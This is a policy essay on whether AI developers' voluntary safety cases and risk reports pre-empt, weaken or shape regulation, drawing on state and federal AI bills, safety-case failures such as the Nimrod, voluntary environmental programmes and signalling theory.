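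Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign would cost citizens 10 and win them a law worth 15. They would gain 5, so they campaign, and industry pays 100 to comply. Now suppose that firms do part of what the law would require before it passes, at a cost of 40. The law would then bring citizens only 8 more, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign and industry saves 60.

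Citizens are also better off in this example. The voluntary measures are worth 7 to them (15 minus 8), and they did not have to campaign, whereas the law would have left them with a net gain of only 5. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation benefits both sides in this way. But firms have no reason to offer this much, because they only have to push the remaining value of the law below 10, which takes voluntary measures worth slightly more than 5.

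The good result also depends on citizens knowing what the voluntary measures are worth. If a persuasive document makes measures worth 2 seem worth 7, citizens still don't campaign for regulation, but they end up with 2 instead of 5. Pre-emption does the most harm when companies exaggerate, so outsiders have a strong reason to check what a safety case claims.

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on toxic emissions in the United States. Firms reduced their emissions more in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which suggests that they were responding to the threat of regulation. The finding doesn't show that the reductions stopped any laws.

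In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested whether voluntary action by firms reduces the demand for environmental laws. In experiments, they varied what voters, activists and government officials learned about firms' voluntary programmes, then measured how much government regulation they wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was largest when every company in the industry had joined.

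If people react to AI companies in the same way, safety frameworks should hold off regulation better than risk reports do, since a dozen developers have published frameworks and only Anthropic regularly reports on all its models. But the comparison with pollution is imperfect, because an environmental programme reduces a harm that people already understand, while a risk report may tell readers about a danger for the first time. In the example, a frank report could raise the value of a law from 15 to 25.

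Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. The shift was most noticeable among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI. Bullock attributes it to the model's hacking abilities, not to the risk assessment that Anthropic published that month. Still, a developer trying to reduce demand for regulation would have been unlikely to make that announcement.

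### From company policy to law

Karnofsky hoped that voluntary practice would become a floor for regulation, and to some extent it has. Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, RAISE and the EU's rules. California's legislators were unusually explicit about this in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they wrote that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The theory of pre-emption would predict that a voluntary programme would make legislators less likely to impose such a requirement.

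The legislators drew on advice from academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which lawmakers would build on the industry's expertise while making sure that someone independent could check its safety claims. It also found that AI companies had not yet settled on norms for transparency, even though several had been publishing frameworks for more than a year.

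California's SB 53 relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. It protects whistleblowers, but companies do not have to hire outside evaluators and need only disclose how far any were involved. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits and barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis describes SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and its approach as "light-touch".

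The same thing happened in New York within a few months. The version of RAISE that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had a similar ban on dangerous releases, required an annual independent audit, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Cooley, the March 2026 amendments removed the ban and the audit and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also required reports for new models and regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

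The duties that survived in both states were largely things leading developers already did. Those that were dropped would have made the companies change their behaviour or let someone else judge it. This pattern fits the idea that voluntary practice sets the most the law requires as well as the least, but it has other possible explanations. Hochul objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). New York was also under pressure from the federal government. President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

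Karnofsky sees mixed results. He thinks the most promising legislation has mostly required companies to have a policy like Anthropic's, and he has not seen a law come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in development. In his experience, policymakers care enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. He concludes that developers should volunteer more measures that don't slow them down, so that legislators have more to require. A sceptic could accept all his observations and conclude that developers can keep the law weak by volunteering little.

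Making a practice compulsory also constrains companies less than it might seem to. Under SB 53, a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. When Anthropic published its compliance framework in December 2025, it said the law ensured that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly", but companies can still abandon them openly. Two months later, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to drop the implied promise to pause. It explained the change publicly, and nothing in SB 53 required it to keep the promise.

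### Anthropic's requests before October 2026

Anthropic has used its documents to argue for a law, whereas a company that wanted to prevent regulation would cite its voluntary reports as proof that no law was needed. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that in June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, Dario Amodei urged legislators to write transparency rules instead.

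A month later, Anthropic set out its preferred rules in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework and system cards, and lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic suggested that the rules might start at around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. It noted that it and several rivals already published such documents, and argued that a law would stop them from withdrawing the disclosures as their models became more powerful. It gave a similar reason for endorsing SB 53, saying that competition could otherwise tempt companies to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes.

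This is good evidence that Anthropic did not want to prevent all regulation, but it gave up little by asking for a law that would make its competitors do what it was already doing. It also opposed "rigid government-imposed standards", because methods for testing models go out of date within months. That objection is technically reasonable, but it also favours rules that let companies set their own standards. Whether Anthropic was strengthening the law or weakening it depends on what legislators would otherwise have passed. In the summer of 2025 the alternative might have been a freeze, so the proposal seems to have strengthened the law.

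By June 2026 Anthropic was calling for a move "beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes a plan under which governments could block models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" and impose fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also asked Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

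The Massachusetts Senate proposed a more demanding rule, under which large developers would have to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the proposal, which put it at odds with other large companies. Anthropic's own policy requires outside review of a risk report only in narrow circumstances, so it was supporting a stricter rule than the one it had set itself. Still, the rule would have been easier for Anthropic to follow than for most developers, because METR was already reviewing its reports.

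### The bill that Politico published

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill looked much less like the work of a company seeking strict regulation. A company spokesperson told Politico it represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

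The draft would have required independent evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and assess developers and their models. A developer could pay its evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

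In return, the federal law would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). States would have kept their laws on child safety and civil rights. Anthropic had supported a state proposal for independent evaluators in Massachusetts, but its own federal draft would apparently have overridden such a law.

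Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Their bill also overrides state laws on frontier AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the override in the discussion draft that preceded it, and Bullock thought the override made that draft harmful on balance, even though he considered it the best federal framework anyone had yet proposed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's version was worse in several respects:

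- Evaluators could certify themselves, without meeting any licensing standard. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.
- The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It had to consider the harm that blocking a model would do, but had no instruction to weigh the harm of leaving it available.
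- State legislatures and courts could not have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules.

Hashim concedes that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. The draft would also have required outside evaluation, which neither SB 53 nor RAISE does. Anthropic was therefore proposing more scrutiny of developers than existing law in California and New York requires, but less freedom for states to go further. It was also proposing a weaker law than the main bill before Congress.

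Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, responded within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft was a basis for discussion with a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the company would revise the override so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut down a model. He also accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

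Cimino's defence of the thresholds was weaker. The figures of 50 people and $1 billion came directly from California law, as Cimino said, but in SB 53 they define the risks that a company must describe and manage. In Anthropic's draft they determined when the government could ask a court to stop a model. A sensible threshold for reporting may be far too high for deciding when to intervene. Anthropic had also added the word "imminent", which made the power considerably narrower than the "significant risk" wording in its June proposal.

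Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The company had some reason to worry, because a federal export-control directive had led it to take two of its models offline for all customers earlier in 2026. Cimino said the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse. After that experience, Anthropic could sincerely want a judge to have the final word, though the same provision would also protect its revenue.

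Such a law would also change the incentives for writing risk reports. The Commerce Department would need evidence to convince a court, and Mowshowitz expects that the government's only source of information inside the company would be the evaluator the developer chose. A frank public report would then be some of the best evidence available against the developer that published it.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

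OpenAI has come closest to proposing that voluntary action replace binding rules. In its March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, it suggested that companies cooperating voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state laws on the security of frontier models. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains only a limited provision of this sort, which lets a developer meet its duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that the state has judged at least as strict.

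Ball (2025) makes a respectable argument for such exchanges in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Ball proposes that developers could choose to have a private body certify them, and in return get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The government would authorise and oversee the certifying bodies. Ball thinks that a central regulator could not adapt fast enough to AI, and that competition between private bodies would produce better methods. The main difficulty, which Bullock also saw in Anthropic's draft, is that competing bodies may attract clients by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the scheme would at least make explicit what a developer receives for its safety efforts.

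OpenAI has not opposed every state rule. It welcomed RAISE when Hochul signed it, while asking for a federal law. In Massachusetts it objected to the evaluator proposal but suggested a requirement similar to one in an Illinois bill, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Some of its leaders have been more hostile than the company. Its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored RAISE.

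In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google also supported overriding state laws on frontier AI. It later signed the EU's Code but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. All three companies had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including removing penalties that would apply before any harm had occurred, and later told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

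### Who prevented, delayed, weakened or shaped the rules?

A company prevents a rule if legislators would have passed it without the company's efforts, and delays it if they pass it later than they otherwise would have. It weakens a rule if it persuades them to remove or soften a duty. Shaping is broader, because a company can influence a law's design without weakening it. The table records what each company tried to do, since there is seldom enough evidence to say that its efforts changed the outcome.

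| Developer | Prevent or delay | Weaken | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws | Asked for changes to SB 1047; drafted a weaker alternative to the FRONTIER Act | Proposed in 2025 much of what SB 53 now requires |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047; sought relief from state laws | Objected to the Massachusetts evaluator proposal | Asked California to accept other commitments as compliance |
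| Google | Opposed SB 1047; supported a federal override | Opposed the Massachusetts proposal | Signed the EU Code while criticising it |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | Refused to sign the EU Code | Little evidence |

There is little sign that voluntary documents caused the veto of SB 1047, the clearest case of regulation being held off. Newsom's main public objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give people a false sense of security. He did not argue that company frameworks had made a law unnecessary, and a year later he signed a law that made such frameworks compulsory.

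The executive order that Trump signed shortly before the FRONTIER Act's discussion draft appeared in June 2026 is a more plausible example of companies pre-empting regulation. It has federal agencies review new frontier models only if developers agree. Leading developers were already voluntarily letting government researchers test their models, which probably made it easier for the administration to stop short of compulsory reviews. If so, the companies' private cooperation did more to hold off a binding rule than anything they published.

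## What happened when other industries published safety cases and voluntary reports?

AI developers have published safety cases for less than two years, too short a time to tell whether a developer's reason for writing one predicts its quality. Other industries have longer records, and in some of them investigators or economists have tried to work out why organisations took part and have compared the organisations' documents with what happened.

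### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had been refuelling in mid-air. Most probably, fuel overflowed from a tank, ran back along the fuselage and entered a compartment containing a pipe at about 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no system for putting it out.

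The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod, because regulations introduced in 2002 required one for military aircraft. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had built the Nimrod, completed the first two phases, and a ministry project team finished the safety case in 2005. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry into the loss and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

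According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately hid the scale of these gaps from its customer. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team later rated the fatal hazard "tolerable".

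Anyone who worked on the aircraft could have caught some of the mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists several. The writers relied on a fire detection and suppression system that the compartment did not have. They thought the hot pipe was used only while the engines were starting, but crews used it throughout the flight. They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the fleet was having about one leak a fortnight. The full safety case was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE site. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the safety case existed.

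Haddon-Cave inferred from people's conduct, such as signing off reports they had not read, that they wanted a finished document that met the requirement. He thought this motive was common in military safety cases, and that consultants often padded them to justify their invoices. Lord Cullen had heard similar evidence during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. According to that evidence, train operators wrote safety cases mainly to comply with regulations, and auditors checked the paper trail without asking whether the safety case was any good.

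A compliance motive explains only part of what went wrong with the Nimrod. The ministry was also reorganising and trying to cut a fifth of its support costs, which distracted its staff from safety. Someone who believed the aircraft was safe could have made many of the same mistakes.

The Nimrod safety case was compulsory and unpublished, so it is poor evidence about companies that publish voluntarily, but better evidence about what could happen as California, New York and the European Union make parts of the practice compulsory. Publication might have helped, since any mechanic who read the document could have pointed out that the fire suppression system did not exist. Outsiders can't inspect an AI company's safeguards in the same way, but its engineers can, which is a good reason to let the engineers read the unredacted safety case.

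Feakins and colleagues warn that AI developers could end up with the same "paper safety". They also object to a suggestion in the AI literature that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for less capable systems. The Nimrod case supports their objection, because the design flaws were decades old and the organisations had a good opportunity to find them.

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable", but he recommended renaming them "risk cases" to remind people that they were managing a risk and should not assume safety. Feakins and colleagues note that the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. A new name would not have made QinetiQ read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave also wanted the documents to be short, written in-house and easy to understand, with front-line staff heavily involved. Anthropic's reports have "risk" in their name, as he wanted,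 and the company's own staff write them, but at 186 pages they are not short.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes covered more than 100 management practices but did not say how far a company had to reduce its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year and reported it to the association, which had not expelled anyone for falling short.

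King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms, 130 to 160 of which were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

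Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, though they may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. They did not improve faster after joining, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that membership did not help. The models also explained little of the variation in how fast firms improved.

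King and Lenox thought companies joined mainly to protect the industry's reputation. The association said it wanted to improve public perception as well as performance. The firms most likely to join were large, well known and concentrated in chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Dirtier firms also had a reason to join, because membership made them harder to tell apart from cleaner ones.

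The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after the programme began, while members improved at about the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest this may be because the programme drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, a voluntary programme can do some good even when its members change very little.

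Responsible Care resembles AI developers' safety frameworks more than a safety case, because its member companies promised to follow certain practices and did not have to argue that the result was safe enough. Like Responsible Care's codes, the frameworks set few clear limits. But nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study with AI developers, because there are too few of them and no agreed measure of catastrophic risk to compare them on.

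### Power companies and greenhouse gases

In the 1990s, American companies could report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary registry run by the Department of Energy. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared the reductions that electric utilities reported with their actual emissions. Participants as a group reported reductions while their emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. Taking part had no significant effect on how a company's carbon intensity changed.

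A company could accurately report a project that reduced emissions and leave out growth elsewhere in its business. By 1999, according to the environmental group NRDC, 100 power companies had reported reductions from more than 450 projects, but the industry's carbon dioxide emissions were about 20% higher than in 1990.

Kim and Lyon inferred a political motive from who took part. The companies that joined the registry tended to be large and under strong pressure from regulators. Companies under pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join, which suggests these groups regarded the registry as greenwash, a way for companies to look greener than they were.

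Participants could also hope for a more direct reward, because in 2002 the White House promised transferable credits to companies that could show real reductions. The credits might have been valuable under a later law, but the Department of Energy decided in 2005 that it had no authority to award them, as Lewis (2025) recounts in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*. Lewis, writing for a free-market advocacy group, supports abolishing the reporting rules, which were still in effect in 2025.

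Selective reporting is a serious danger in AI too. A developer could publish a careful safety case for one model and say nothing about a riskier one that only its staff use. Anthropic's reports make this harder because they cover the whole company. Economists were able to expose the utilities' selective reporting because they had separate figures for each company's total emissions, but there is no such figure for the risk from an AI company. Reports can also mislead by being too gloomy. *Greenwash vs. Brownwash* extends Kim and Lyon's theory to companies that understate their environmental performance.

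The Climate Challenge, which ran from 1995 to 2000, had a more encouraging result. Utilities signed agreements with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each company chose its own target, faced no penalty for missing it and could leave whenever it liked. Their motive, avoiding regulation, was unusually easy to establish. The president of the utilities' trade association praised the voluntary approach and said the industry would keep "opposing government and international mandates". The department wrote that a successful voluntary effort might make regulation unnecessary.

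In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 large utilities that produced 61% of the country's electricity. They separated companies that signed at an official ceremony in March 1995 from those that joined later. They first estimated what made a company likely to join early, late or never, because those traits might have affected its emissions anyway. Then they compared how much carbon dioxide each group emitted per unit of electricity.

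Early joiners reduced their emissions more than non-participants, but late joiners did not, and the programme as a whole had no significant effect. The early joiners faced more political pressure, were better known, had already spent more on controlling pollution and had helped to negotiate the programme. Late joiners could sign up after others had made it look successful, and by then staying out had become embarrassing. One environmental organisation put a utility on its list of the worst polluters partly because the utility had not joined.

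The companies with the strongest reason to prevent regulation therefore did the most to reduce emissions. This fits the economic theory of pre-emption, in which companies must offer something of value to prevent a law. It also suggests that a self-interested motive is a poor reason to dismiss what a company has done. However, the early joiners were already investing in cleaner plants, so some of their improvement might have happened without the programme. Only 18 of the 124 agreements came after the ceremony, so a modest improvement among the late joiners would have been hard to detect.

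The distinction between early and late joiners could be useful for AI. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework and also scored highest in Stelling and colleagues' comparison. But those scores measure what companies wrote, whereas Delmas and Montes-Sancho could measure actual emissions.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest parallel to frontier AI, because in both fields a few technology companies are deploying systems that learn from data and that nobody fully knows how to test. In September 2017 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration invited developers to publish voluntary safety self-assessments. It suggested twelve topics, including cybersecurity and what the car does when something fails. It set no pass mark and did not approve the assessments. Waymo, Google's sister company, published a safety report the next month.

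Critics complained that many of the self-assessments read like marketing brochures. They inferred that companies wanted to reassure the public, because the companies typically described how seriously they took safety without giving enough test results for anyone to check. That inference is reasonable, but a company might also have left out results because it feared helping competitors.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Uber published its first self-assessment that November, shortly before it resumed testing on public roads, so it probably hoped to regain trust. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and it also blamed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk and supervising its drivers. The board recommended that self-assessments be compulsory for companies testing on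 public roads and that the road-safety agency evaluate them.

The industry's later documents are closer to safety cases. Uber's self-driving unit published a framework in 2020 that divided the claim that its cars were safe into smaller claims. Aurora bought the unit and published its own framework in 2021, and Waymo described its method in 2023. Buhl and colleagues cite Waymo's work as an example of safety cases spreading into industries related to AI. These documents mostly explain how the companies argue for safety, and they omit much of the evidence that a particular car is safe. Anthropic's risk reports go further because they apply their arguments to named models.

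Readers of Waymo's safety case can also check it against crash data. Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare self-driving cars with human drivers, and since 2021 the road-safety agency has required companies to report crashes. If a company's cars crashed more than it had predicted, outsiders could find out within months. AI developers can count smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no accident rate to check. Readers therefore have to rely much more on the quality of an AI developer's argument.

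### Voluntary schemes that improved safety

Nuclear power is the best counter-example to the failures. American operators run a self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Members therefore had good reason to take the institute's criticism seriously, even when it was private.

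This is good evidence for voluntary inspection, but not for publication. The nuclear industry also had few companies, and regulation kept competition between them low. AI has few leading companies too, but they compete fiercely, and the laws in California and New York do not let a regulator stop a model merely because its developer's safety case is poor.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that said his research with Lenox contributed directly to the reform. He thinks voluntary programmes work better when campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, and when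 third parties check compliance. A voluntary safety case could attract similar outside criticism if it contains enough detail for researchers to find the problems.

Compulsory disclosure may also succeed where the voluntary registry failed, since companies can't choose to report only their successes. In *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, Muller (2024) studied a later national programme that required power plants and other large sites to report their emissions publicly. He calls disclosure laws a "potentially powerful" way to change companies' behaviour.

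There is much less evidence about whether safety cases themselves make anything safer. Buhl and colleagues found that most practitioners consider them effective but that few studies have tested this, partly because serious accidents are rare. There is no clear example of a company that made its product safer simply by choosing to publish a safety case. In the most successful schemes, someone outside the company could check what it reported and act against it if the work was poor.

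## Can the motive be told from the document?

Economists have compared chemical firms and power companies statistically, but there are too few AI developers to do the same, so a reader who wonders about a developer's motive has to start from the document. Unfortunately, a developer that wants outsiders to find its mistakes may publish the same text as one that only wants to look as though it does.

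Economists study such problems as signalling games. A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver tries to infer it from what the sender does. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, describes two extreme outcomes. In a separating equilibrium, each type of sender behaves differently, so the receiver can work out which type it is dealing with. In a pooling equilibrium, every type sends the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. (An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody would gain by changing their own behaviour.)

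Here, a developer is candid if its managers want readers to form an accurate view of its risks, even an unflattering one, and image-conscious if they mainly want readers to think well of the company. Whether readers can tell the two types apart from what they publish depends largely on what each would lose by publishing a particular statement.

### Statements that cost nothing

Any developer can write that it takes safety seriously. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because the developer loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the interests of sender and receiver differ somewhat, a sender using cheap talk reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies. Communication can be more informative when their interests are closer.

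Suppose a developer knows its safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Readers want to trust the developer exactly as much as the score warrants, but the developer wants them to trust it 10 points more. If readers believed exact figures, a developer with a score of 50 would report 60. Readers would then discount the figures, and developers could no longer credibly report exact scores.

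A cruder code can still work, in which developers with scores below 30 describe themselves as "weak" and those above 30 as "strong". Readers who hear "weak" assume a score of 15, the average of that group, and readers who hear "strong" assume 65. A developer with a score of exactly 30 would like to be trusted at 40, which is 25 points from either assumption, so it has no reason to prefer one word to the other. Developers below 30 prefer "weak" and those above 30 prefer "strong", because that word leads readers to assume a score closer to the trust they want.

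If the developer wants only one extra point of trust, the code can have as many as seven grades. If it wants 10 extra points, no code with three or more grades works, and if it wants 25 or more, readers learn nothing from its words. A developer might want only a little extra trust because too much would also hurt it, for instance if customers gave its model more freedom than the model could safely handle.

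Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" resemble this kind of code, but Bowman's team used words because it did not think anyone could justify a number. A biased author and a careful one could therefore both write "very low".

Most of a safety case is not cheap talk, because reviewers can check some of its claims and a false one can bring legal trouble. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Published safety cases fall between the two, with different sentences in the same document at different points.

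### Signals that cost some senders more

An expensive or difficult action can reveal what words cannot. But *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) showed that such a signal can distinguish good senders from bad ones only if it is more expensive or difficult for the bad ones.

In his example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and the employer can't tell which is which. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers a half. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everybody else. A less productive worker would have only 0.5 left after paying for the education, so does better to take the lower wage. A more productive worker would have 1.25 left, so gets the education. The employer can now tell the two groups apart, even though education is assumed to make nobody more productive.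 Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

If education were equally hard for both groups to get, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it. The length of a risk report fails Spence's test for the same reason. A company can fill 186 pages whether or not its managers are candid, and may find it easier if nobody has to investigate awkward questions first. A long report shows that the developer had staff to spare. Spence similarly notes that a signal in the job market can be informative about one kind of ability and useless for another.

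Opening the company's records to an outside reviewer is a better signal. Any developer that does this gives up staff time and risks leaks, but one with something to hide also risks being found out. That extra risk shrinks if the developer can stop the reviewer from publishing, because it can then invite a review and suppress an unfavourable one. Anthropic had that power over the review of the misalignment section of its August 2026 report. The review is therefore weaker evidence of the company's candour than one it could not have vetoed, however good the reviewers were.

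*Decoding Intentions*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI policy. It warned that such signals can conflict with privacy and security, and that they sometimes confuse part of the audience. For example, a security specialist may take a redaction as a sign of care, while a journalist may think the developer is hiding something.

Employers in Spence's model can also correct their beliefs about what education shows, because they see who works well after hiring them. Readers of safety cases seldom find out which developers were candid, so they could treat a certain kind of document as a sign of candour for years without any evidence that it is one.

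Signalling can also be wasteful. In Spence's example, if the two groups of workers were the same size and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5. Once signalling starts, even the more productive workers end up with only 1.25. Similarly, if readers rewarded elaborate documents, developers could move safety researchers from research to writing, and readers would still learn little about the developers' motives.

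### When silence looks like bad news

If developers cannot lie but can keep quiet, readers can learn something from their silence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose box may contain anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller can say nothing or can truthfully state a minimum number. Buyers who hear nothing should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". Buyers who hear "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague.

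Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to report. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman leaves out must be very unfavourable, so the salesman reports everything that matters. Economists call this "unravelling", because each group of firms that discloses makes it harder for the rest to stay silent.

Suppose, for example, firms' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each firm knows its own score, and readers assume a silent firm has the average score of all silent firms. If nobody publishes, that average is 50, so every firm above 50 gains by publishing. The remaining silent firms then average 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on down to zero.

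Now suppose publishing hurts a firm as much as losing 10 points of its readers' trust, perhaps because it takes staff time, reveals secrets to rivals or risks a lawsuit. At first, silent firms get 50 points of trust, so only firms above 60 gain by publishing. The remaining silent firms then average 30, so those above 40 publish too. The table shows both versions.

| Round | Lowest score worth publishing, if publication is free | Lowest score worth publishing, at a cost of 10 |
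|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 25 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 22.5 |
| In the end | 0 | 20 |

With a publishing cost of 10, the process stops at a score of 20. A firm with that score gets 10 whether it publishes (20 minus the cost) or stays silent (the average of scores from 0 to 20). More generally, a firm with score T is indifferent when T minus the cost equals the average score below T. If scores are evenly spread, that average is T/2, so T is twice the cost. By the formula in Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a cost of 50 would keep every firm silent.

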